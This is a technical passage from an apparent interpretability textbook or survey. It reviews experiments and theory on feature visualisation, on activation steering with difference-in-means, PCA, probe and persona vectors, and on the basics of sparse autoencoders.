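In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether visualisations help people identify which part of an image activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1, made two copies and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Both copies show the same scene, so recognising the kind of scene the unit prefers doesn't help. A visualisation that shows whether the unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole head should help a great deal.

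The experiment involved 323 online participants and compared five conditions: visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and no reference images. Accuracy was 60% without references, 67% with visualisations, and 66% or 67% with each of the other kinds of reference. Two of the researchers also took the test, and did at most six percentage points better than the online participants.

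Some simple rules did almost as well without any reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose covered patch had the least contrast. The visualisations therefore added about four percentage points to what a person could achieve by assuming that units respond to prominent objects. Photographs no longer had an advantage in this task, and helped about as much as visualisations did.

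A fixed-size square is a crude intervention because it may cover only part of the relevant feature or much of its surroundings. Accuracy tended to rise when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. The experiment also covered only 18 units, and a few were much easier than the rest.

### Larger models are no easier to interpret

Both experiments used one fairly old network, and newer ones could plausibly give better results. If superposition makes units hard to interpret, a larger network could have room for more features to get their own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-photograph task on nine models. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 participants judged 767 units.

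Scale made no practical difference to how well people could interpret the units. Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs as references, whichever model the units came from. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. Visualisations were less helpful than photographs in every model where the researchers tested both. Accuracy with visualisations tended to be lower for the models that classify images best.

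A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had significantly more useful visualisations than the ordinary version, presumably because there was less noise for the search to exploit, but photographs still worked better. The researchers did not test visualisations of vision transformers because they had doubts about the procedure of Ghiasi and colleagues. It adds large-scale noise to the image, which they thought made it close to a random search.

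The next table summarises the experiments.

| Task | Participants | Visualisations | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Two covered copies of one photograph | 323 | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |
| Two photographs, nine models | over 1,900 | lower than for photographs | about 80% | not tested |

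The 80% figure applies only to the easiest version of the task, in which the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. The researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were visualisations. The researchers also checked whether the most activating images might form a separate cluster with its own meaning, but the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. Participants had apparently learned what the images that activate the unit most look like, but little about how it responds to other images.

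All of these experiments study single units, so part of the difficulty may come from the choice of target.

### The sanity check

Geirhos and colleagues tested visualisations of output units without human participants. They chose output units because researchers know in advance what each one should respond to. A network's output unit for "cat" receives its input through many earlier layers, whose units respond to features such as fur, ears or paws. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

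They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations for each with the method of Olah and colleagues. They then ran these images and ordinary photographs through Inception-V1 and compared the activations in each layer. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two inputs rank a layer's values in a similar order from least to most active. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled the result:

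score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, s_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between two photographs of different classes. Suppose in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.30, and a cat visualisation and a cat photograph at 0.35. The score is then (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.25. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

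The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The low scores in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, because these layers respond to edges and colours, and a picture of a cat can have different edges and colours from a photograph of one. The measure is also less informative in layers where two cat photographs are hardly more alike than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where that difference was below 0.01. The scores in the middle layers matter more, because Olah and colleagues had described some of these layers as responding to parts of objects. A good cat visualisation should activate units for cat parts, but on this measure the cat visualisations activated them no more than a photograph of something else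 did.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unusual image would fail such a test by recalculating the two baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new pictures of the same classes, and NINCO has only objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. A mild shift in the data is therefore unlikely to explain why the visualisations failed. But both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar collection, so they may have been unusual in the same way. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control, because drawings, like visualisations, differ from photographs in most of their details.

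Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. Their evidence directly supports the narrower claim that one network processes one method's visualisations of output classes along largely different paths from photographs. They suggest that this difference could be why photographs helped participants more than visualisations did. That is plausible, but the human experiments used units inside the network, which the sanity check did not cover.

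### What the highest and lowest activation leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a visualisation is certain to reveal what a unit does. They assume that the search finds the inputs that give the unit its highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. They then ask how well someone with this information can predict the unit's activation for a new input.

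Take two units that look at a single pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

A(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

B(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

| Brightness | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units reach their minimum activation of 0 at black and their maximum of 1 at white, so their visualisations are identical. At mid-grey, A is almost inactive and B is almost fully active. Someone who has only the visualisation cannot tell which unit it came from, so they cannot tell whether the activation at mid-grey is closer to the minimum or the maximum, and any prediction they make for it is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the two units.

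The theorem extends this to much larger classes of function. Guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues show that no way of reading a visualisation can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the standard way, for piecewise linear functions, or for functions that only rise or only fall. Every function in these classes has the same visualisation as another function on which the reader does no better than the midpoint guess. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions, the error that nobody can rule out is a quarter of the range.

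Visualisations fully determine very few kinds of function. They determine constant functions, and also straight-line functions of one input, because two points fix a line. If a function has a known and sufficiently low limit on how fast it can change, a visualisation can show whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but not its exact value.

The minimum and maximum of a straight-line function of several inputs, and the points where it reaches them, do not in general determine the function. With two pixels p and q, each between 0 and 1, the functions p and 1 − q both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0). At (1, 1), however, p gives 1 and 1 − q gives 0. Regularisation can help. If the search caps the overall size of the image but not the individual pixel values, the best image has pixel values proportional to the unit's weights,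 which distinguishes the two functions.

### Whether the standard is too strict

Predicting the response to every input is too strict a definition of understanding. The theorem is about the worst prediction over all possible inputs, and most possible images are static that no user would give to a classifier. A researcher who labels a unit "dog heads" and correctly predicts its response to nine out of ten photographs has learned something about it.

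The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that each function has a misleading counterpart, but doesn't show how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often this happens, because answering that would require a detailed theory of which networks training tends to produce.

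The theorem is compatible with the human experiments because participants can do better than chance if their assumptions about images happen to suit the units they see, although they can't know in advance which units those are. The same reasoning applies to top-activating photographs, which also come only from the extreme end of a unit's range, yet participants reached 92% accuracy with them. The theorem therefore can't explain why photographs work better than visualisations, and it doesn't make either of them useless. It does mean that a picture of the maximum can never establish on its own what a unit does. The drop in accuracy for slightly less extreme photographs suggests that this limitation matters in practice.

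If the theory is right, simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 that had human interpretability scores. They started the search from a photograph and measured how sharply the gradient turned between the first steps. Units with smaller turns tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score). A second measure, how far the whole search path departed from a straight line, did not correlate significantly with the scores, so support for the theory is tentative.

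### Whether newer methods pass

One response to these results is to make the visualisations more like photographs. VITAL does this by matching the activations of real images, so it might do better on the sanity check. Geirhos and colleagues recommended running the check on every new method, but there appears to be no published result for VITAL or any other newer method.

The closest evidence comes from a comparison of five dog breeds in ResNet50. Görgün and colleagues recorded the activations of photographs and visualisations in the layer just before the output and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the clusters formed by real photographs of each breed, while the images made with the Fourier method collapsed to a single point far from all the clusters. This is encouraging, but the middle layers are a harder test, since even the older visualisations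 had begun to resemble photographs near the output of Inception-V1. VITAL also may not pass the sanity check because it matches how strongly each channel responds across the image but not where it responds, whereas the check compares values position by position.

Passing the check would not be conclusive either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if every cow in the training data stood on grass, a picture of realistic cows on grass would do well on the check even for a unit that detects only grass. Top-activating photographs have the same weakness, and they pass automatically because the network processes them like any other photograph.

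### Exploratory and confirmatory use

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses about what a unit detects (exploratory use), but not as evidence that those hypotheses are true (confirmatory use). The human experiments support this distinction, since people learn something from visualisations but too little to rely on.

For the dog-fur unit that Olah and colleagues studied, the varied visualisations were exploratory. The photograph of the spoon was a first step towards confirmation, because the "dog's head" hypothesis would not have predicted it. A fuller test would use new photographs of fur without dogs and of dogs with little visible fur, including some that excite the unit only moderately.

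Both Olah and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues advise pairing visualisations with dataset examples. This can correct individual labels, as with the unit that responded to pebbles in a photograph of a lizard, but whether it helps on average is less clear. In the experiment with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues expected people to do best when shown both kinds of image. The group given five photographs and four visualisations for each unit did no better than those who saw only one kind.

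Confirming a visualisation matters most when the person inspecting the network did not train it. Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour on natural images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisation.

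## Activation steering: changing a direction and watching the output

Whereas feature visualisation changes a network's input, activation steering changes the activation itself. The basic operation is an addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer and one token position, v is the steering vector, and α sets its strength. A negative α reverses the vector's direction. The network's weights stay fixed.

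### One steering vector from start to finish

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector that makes GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, write about weddings. Their experiment has the five steps of any steering study.

1. Choose a layer and the token positions to change. They tried one layer after another, and added the vector from the start of the user's text.
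2. Obtain v. They ran the model on the prompt "weddings" and on a blank prompt of the same length, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
3. Choose α. They used 1.
4. Generate text with the vector in place. The model continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said".
5. Score the output. They counted how many continuations contained wedding-related words.

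Without steering, about 2% of the continuations contained such words. With the vector added at layer 6, the best layer, more than 90% did.

Steering works differently, at least in part, from adding a word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of the text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Both methods lowered it by 11% to 13% on sentences about weddings. On unrelated sentences, the extra word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged.

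### Where the vector comes from

A single pair of prompts is quick to try but unreliable, because the prompts differ in more than the intended concept. Turner and colleagues could turn a hostile sentence friendly with the difference between "Love" and "Hate", but not with the difference between "Love" and a blank prompt. This is probably because subtracting "Hate" from "Love" cancels much of what they share as one-word prompts about feelings.

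The difference in means extends this to many examples:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of varied pairs, so that accidental differences between individual prompts largely average out. It also adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the difference in means is the constant shift v that minimises the average of ‖h₋ + v − h₊‖², where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for a pair with and without the concept. This quantity is the squared distance between the shifted activation and its target. Its gradient with respect to v is the average of 2v − 2(h₊ − h₋), which is zero when v equals the average difference. Even the best constant shift can fit poorly if the difference varies a lot from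 pair to pair.

Two other methods find a direction from the same recordings. One is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applies it to the differences within 5 to 128 pairs. PCA doesn't determine which way along this line is positive, so the researcher sets the sign afterwards. The other method is to train a linear probe to detect the concept and use its weights as the steering vector.

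These methods can give different directions even in a layer with two units. Suppose a cheerful tone adds (2, 0) to the activation and a change of topic adds some multiple of (1, 1). If the topics are balanced, the difference in means is (2, 0). If topic varies more than tone, PCA on the raw activations gives roughly (1, 1), which is the topic direction. PCA on differences within pairs that share a topic gives the direction of the first unit, which is the tone direction. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the topic. This probe detects tone perfectly but is a poor steering vector, because adding (1, −1) has the same effect as adding the cheerful tone (2, 0) and also shifting the topic by (−1, −1).

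A researcher can also train a vector on the model's outputs, starting with an arbitrary direction and using gradient descent to adjust it until intervening along it has the desired effect. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with the others on positive and negative film reviews. To test a direction, they replaced the activation's value along it with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment, and counted how often the model's prediction flipped.

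The table also gives each direction's cosine with the difference in means, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosines come from the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the flips come from the best layer of Pythia-1.4B.

| Source of the direction | Cosine with difference in means | Flips, template reviews | Flips, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs | 0.87 | 100% | 53.5% |
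| Linear probe | 0.99 | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 1 | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.005 | 0% | 0.6% |

All four methods found similar directions, which all worked far better than a random one. The template reviews differed only in a few positive or negative words, so there was little other variation for PCA to detect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) used more varied prompts in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and got cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32 between the PCA and difference-in-means directions.

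Training on outputs gave the most flips, but it had an advantage because it used the same kind of replacement as the test. A search this flexible may also find a vector that produces the output without matching anything the model normally represents. Turner and colleagues describe earlier work that used gradient descent to find vectors that each made the model reproduce a particular sentence almost perfectly. The model is unlikely to have already had a direction for every one of those sentences.

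### Adding a direction and removing one

The layer with two units and three concepts shows what an addition does to other concepts. Its directions are f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and f3 = (−0.5, −0.866), and an input with only concept 1, at strength 2, gives h = (2, 0). Steering towards concept 2 with α = 3 gives

h′ = (2, 0) + 3 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 2.598)

The dot product with f2 rises from −1 to 2, as intended, but the dot product with f1 also falls from 2 to 0.5, an unintended change to concept 1. Adding αv changes the dot product with any direction f by α(v · f), which for f1 is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. The dot product stays the same only for directions at right angles to v.

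Removing a direction is a different operation, which researchers call directional ablation. For a vector v of length 1 it is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. Removal sets each activation's component along v to zero, so activations that differed only along v become identical. Subtracting a fixed multiple of v would not do this, because it would remove too little from some activations and too much from others.

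| Operation | h′ | h′ · f1 | h′ · f2 | h′ · f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Add 3 × f2 | (0.5, 2.598) | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Remove f2 | (1.5, 0.866) | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The last row shows that removal has side effects too. Removing concept 2's direction lowers the reading for concept 1 from 2 to 1.5, even though the input did not contain concept 2.

Researchers add a direction to test whether more of it can produce a behaviour, and remove it to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8B at every layer and token, using film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas still cut accuracy by 18%, so the model had apparently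 stored the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that followed it.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Steering can show that adding a vector is enough to make a model write cheerfully in the situations tested, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when it writes cheerfully without steering. Adding a large vector can produce activations that no real text would produce, and later layers may respond to them unusually. The removal experiment of Tigges and colleagues is better evidence that the model normally uses its sentiment direction. Accuracy stayed above chance after the removal, though, so the model probably also used sentiment information outside that direction.

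Successful steering also doesn't show that the vector is the only one that works. If the next layer takes input only from unit 2, then f2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and (5, 0.866) have the same effect on the output, although they point in very different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath generalise this. A weak push changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J holds the sensitivity of each score to each unit. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v.

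We need experiments to find out whether real models ignore whole directions in this way, and for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath took steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and added random vectors at right angles to them. Classifiers rated the traits nearly the same as before, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. But the random vectors had length 1, which may be too short to matter. When the researchers used random vectors as long as the steering vector, the raw output scores changed by 54% to 105% as much as they had under steering, so the model was far from ignoring these directions.

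In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well. It is therefore risky to call any one of them "the" direction for a behaviour.

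### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on individual inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's personality and opinions, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the seven results. The slope is positive if steering works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

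The slopes varied widely within every set of questions. In several sets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern on 36 such datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

These figures are shifts in scores, and a small shift the wrong way may not change the chosen answer. But a vector that shifts scores the wrong way on half of its inputs does not control the behaviour, even if its average effect is positive.

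The format of the questions explains some of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer was A or B, and Yes or No, so that the vector would not just encode a letter or a word. Steering still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and the favoured one differed between datasets. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

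Braun and colleagues found that a more general predictor of how well steering works is how closely the difference in activations within each training pair matches the direction of the steering vector. Suppose that two pairs for one behaviour have the differences (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2), and two pairs for another have the differences (2, 3) and (2, −3). Averaging the differences gives both behaviours the steering vector (2, 0). The cosine between this vector and each difference is 0.995 for the first behaviour but only 0.55 for the second, where neither pair shows the change that the vector describes. In the real data, closer matches went with larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour formed clearly separate groups along the steering vector.

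More data does not solve this problem. With 200 to 500 training examples, Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector from every random sample (cosines above 0.99), including for behaviours that were hard to steer. A single direction was still a poor description of those behaviours. In a thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a constant shift is too simple for many behaviours. That is plausible, though the experiments don't show what a better description would be.

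A steering vector may also work less well when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues computed vectors under one set of instructions and applied them under another. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually worked in the new one, but their effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a practical problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

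### How strong the push can be

Steering has no visible effect when α is too small and ruins the text when α is too large. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1.4 million steered outputs, covering 150 mostly harmless concepts and 50 prompts. An automatic judge sorted the outputs into three groups. If the target was "contains emojis", an answer without any was under-steered, a coherent answer with some was a success, and a string of emojis was over-steered. As α grew, the success rate rose and then fell.

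The next table gives the success rates by type of concept. Low-level concepts concern formatting, such as emojis or capital letters. Mid-level concepts include asking a clarifying question, and high-level ones include a persona or a topic.

| Model and source of vector | All | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, difference in means | 19% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 11% | 7% | 13% | 13% |
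| Gemma-2-2B, difference in means | 22% | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B, probe | 23% | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, difference in means | 16% | 9% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probe | 18% | 10% | 25% | 22% |

These rates appear to pool all the strengths tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so someone who tunes α for each prompt would do better. Comparing the rows is more informative. Neither source of vectors was consistently better, and formatting was always harder to steer than style or topic.

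*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains the rise and fall with a simplified language model. There, steering with a difference in means multiplies the probability of each possible next token by exp(αM), where α is the steering strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. For example, a vector for joy might have M = 2 for "joyful", M = 1 for "nice" and M = 0 for "table".

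| α | "joyful" | "nice" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| 4 | 82% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.05% |

As the steering strength increases, "nice" at first becomes more likely because it fits the concept, then less likely as the probability of "joyful" grows. Several suitable words are likely at moderate strengths, but at high strengths the model repeats the one most typical of the concept.

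The theory also predicts that, for small α, the model's average prediction error rises by approximately ½ × Var(M) × α², where Var(M) is the variance of M over the likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because training has already brought the error to its minimum. A weak push therefore raises the error very little, and doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. At very large α the error levels off, because transformers rescale the stream before producing the output. When αv is much longer than h, almost nothing of the prompt remains after this step.

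Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models. The error curves had the expected shape, and the probability of most concept words rose and then fell. At α = 200, the most likely next words for a joy vector included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter", and those for a mathematics vector included "algebra" and "geometric". The frequency of the concept in the generated text usually followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases punctuation dominated instead.

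Steering can make text less fluent. Turner and colleagues steered continuations of film reviews from positive to negative in OPT, an open model from Meta. The share of negative continuations rose from 18% to 43%, but perplexity, their measure of poor fluency, rose from 9 to 24. Across their sentiment tests, steering multiplied perplexity by 1.5 to 3. Their wedding vector hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions, but another wedding vector produced broken sentences at α = 100.

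*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports the same conflict for a vector that moves prose between calm and storm. The study tests 224 settings, combining 28 layers with eight strengths. Strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation, and it ranges from 0.05 to 0.5. This ratio makes settings comparable, which α alone does not, because its effect depends on the length of v. Steering worked best in the middle layers at fairly high strengths, where the text also became less coherent. Moving from calm to storm was easier than moving back.

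The best steering strength differs between prompts and concepts, so researchers have looked for ways to find it with less computation. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) fixes the acceptable level of coherence in advance and finds the matching strength α by repeatedly halving the range. This also allows two steering methods to be compared at equal text quality. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome of steering from the activations at the first few generated tokens. A search over α guided by these predictions achieved about 98% of the success of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the useful signal, so it is often possible to predict whether steering will work almost as soon as the model starts writing.

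### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced Anthropic's persona vectors in 2025, applying the difference in means to character traits. Their main practical contribution is to automate the preparation, so researchers no longer have to write contrasting prompts by hand. The vectors are meant for both controlling and monitoring a trait. Monitoring requires only a dot product between the activation and the vector, and it leaves the activation unchanged.

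Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a version of this method for traits such as joy, humour and optimism. They collected 500 responses from a language model instructed to show the trait. For contrast, they used 500 responses showing the opposite trait or, in other experiments, 500 texts generated from an empty prompt. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each response, took the difference between the two group averages, and added it at a middle layer. The language model that had written the trait responses also judged whether each steered answer showed the trait.

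Chen and colleagues mostly used negative α to suppress traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extends the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B to both directions and finds that steering towards an extreme persona made the text incoherent at lower strengths, and more abruptly, than steering towards a neutral style. Perplexity did not fully reflect this difference, and a standard test of instruction following did not detect the early stages of the breakdown. Because a steered model can pass the usual checks while its answers are becoming incoherent, researchers also need to judge the text itself.

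### Steering what a model reports about an image

Researchers steered image models before they steered language models. Turner and colleagues cite 2016 work on image generators, where moving the internal vector along a "smile" direction changed a face's expression. This kind of steering changes the images a network produces. To study how a network represents an image it receives, researchers can steer a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in words.

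*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a steering experiment that does not use a sparse autoencoder. The steering vector has length 1 and points from one state of a visual concept to another, for example from "facing left" to "facing right". The model first receives an image of something facing left, with the request "Describe this image briefly." It then receives the same image and request while the researchers add the vector to its activations. They can add it at the tokens that represent the image, at the last token of the input, or at both.

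Since the image stays the same, a description that switches from left to right would show that the added vector is enough to change the reported orientation. The interpretation depends on where the vector is added. A vector at the image tokens changes the visual information available to later layers, while one at the last token may only make the word "right" more likely. The researchers added their vectors in the language layers and left the image encoder alone, so the experiment doesn't test how the encoder represents orientation. They also didn't search extensively for the best layer or token positions, so a failure to change the description would not show that the model lacks a direction for orientation.

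## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into many features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions from recorded activations. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, consists of a direction and a matching detector. Researchers find out afterwards what each direction represents, whereas to build a steering vector they must first choose a concept and collect examples with and without it.

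Sparse dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied in the 1990s, aims to find a set of directions such that every data point is a weighted sum of only a few of them. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that recovering features from superposition is the same problem. If a layer stores each input as a sum of a few feature directions, a method that finds such sums may also find the features.

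### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation h with d units into a code z, which has one number for each latent. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate copy of the activation, ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

There are usually many more latents than units, often 8 to 32 times as many. To compute a latent's value, the encoder takes the dot product of h with the latent's row of the matrix W_enc, adds the latent's bias from b_enc, and applies the function σ, which in the simplest version is a ReLU. If the bias is negative, the latent stays at zero unless the dot product is large enough to outweigh it. On any one input, nearly all latents are at zero, and researchers call the rest active.

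Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's value in z, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector b_dec. Apart from the constant, the output is a sum of directions, each scaled by a strength, as the linear representation hypothesis describes.

A latent's encoder row detects a feature and its decoder column describes what the feature adds to the activation, so the two can point in different directions. In the earlier example with cheerful tone and topic, the best probe for tone was (1, −1), but a cheerful tone added (2, 0) to the activation. An SAE can store the probe in the encoder and the added direction in the decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat the decoder direction as the representation of the feature, and researchers also steer with it.

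Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty on z)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second makes active latents costly, and λ sets the price. If λ is zero, the SAE can copy activations almost perfectly with codes that nobody can read, and if λ is very large, it switches everything off.

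The original penalty, called L1, is the sum of the entries of z. Training can lower it without making z sparser, because halving every entry of z and doubling every column of W_dec halves the penalty but leaves the copy unchanged. Fixing the length of each column at 1 prevents this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each entry of z by the length of its column when computing the penalty.

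### A sparse code for two units and three concepts

The layer with two units and three concepts shows why the penalty matters. Its directions are f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and f3 = (−0.5, −0.866). Suppose that an SAE has learned these three as its decoder columns, with b_dec at zero. An input with concept 1 at strength 2 and concept 2 at strength 3 gives

h = 2 × f1 + 3 × f2 = (0.5, 2.598)

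The code (2, 3, 0) rebuilds this activation exactly, but so do infinitely many others. Since f1 + f2 + f3 = (0, 0), adding any number t to all three entries gives another code, (2 + t, 3 + t, t), that rebuilds the same activation.

| t | Code | Rebuilt activation | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3, 0) | (0.5, 2.598) | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | (3, 4, 1) | (0.5, 2.598) | 3 | 8 |
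| 2 | (4, 5, 2) | (0.5, 2.598) | 3 | 11 |

Every row has zero reconstruction error, so the best row is the one with the lowest penalty. That row is (2, 3, 0), which matches the concepts actually present. Plain dot products give 0.5, 2 and −2.5, which understates both concepts.

The selection works only because the entries cannot be negative. If they could, t = −2 would give the code (0, 1, −2), whose absolute values add up to 3, so its L1 penalty would be lower than that of (2, 3, 0). Sparsity is also an assumption about the data, so if an input really contained the three concepts at strengths 3, 4 and 1, the SAE would still tend to represent it as (2, 3, 0).

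Finding the sparsest code is a separate optimisation problem for each input, but the encoder has to approximate the solution with one weighted sum and one ReLU per latent. If its rows are f1, f2 and f3, it returns (0.5, 2, 0), which has the right latents active but at the wrong strengths. Other rows would give the correct code, (2, 3, 0), and would also be right for every other mixture of concepts 1 and 2. With those rows, however, latent 1 would be 1 instead of 2 for an input with concept 1 at strength 2 and concept 3 at strength 1. No choice of rows gives the right strengths for every pair of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that using one encoder for all inputs can leave such a gap between its output and the sparsest code.

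Researchers accept the gap for both practical and theoretical reasons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on an SAE, which handles very large datasets easily. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as powerful as the network being studied.

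### Training

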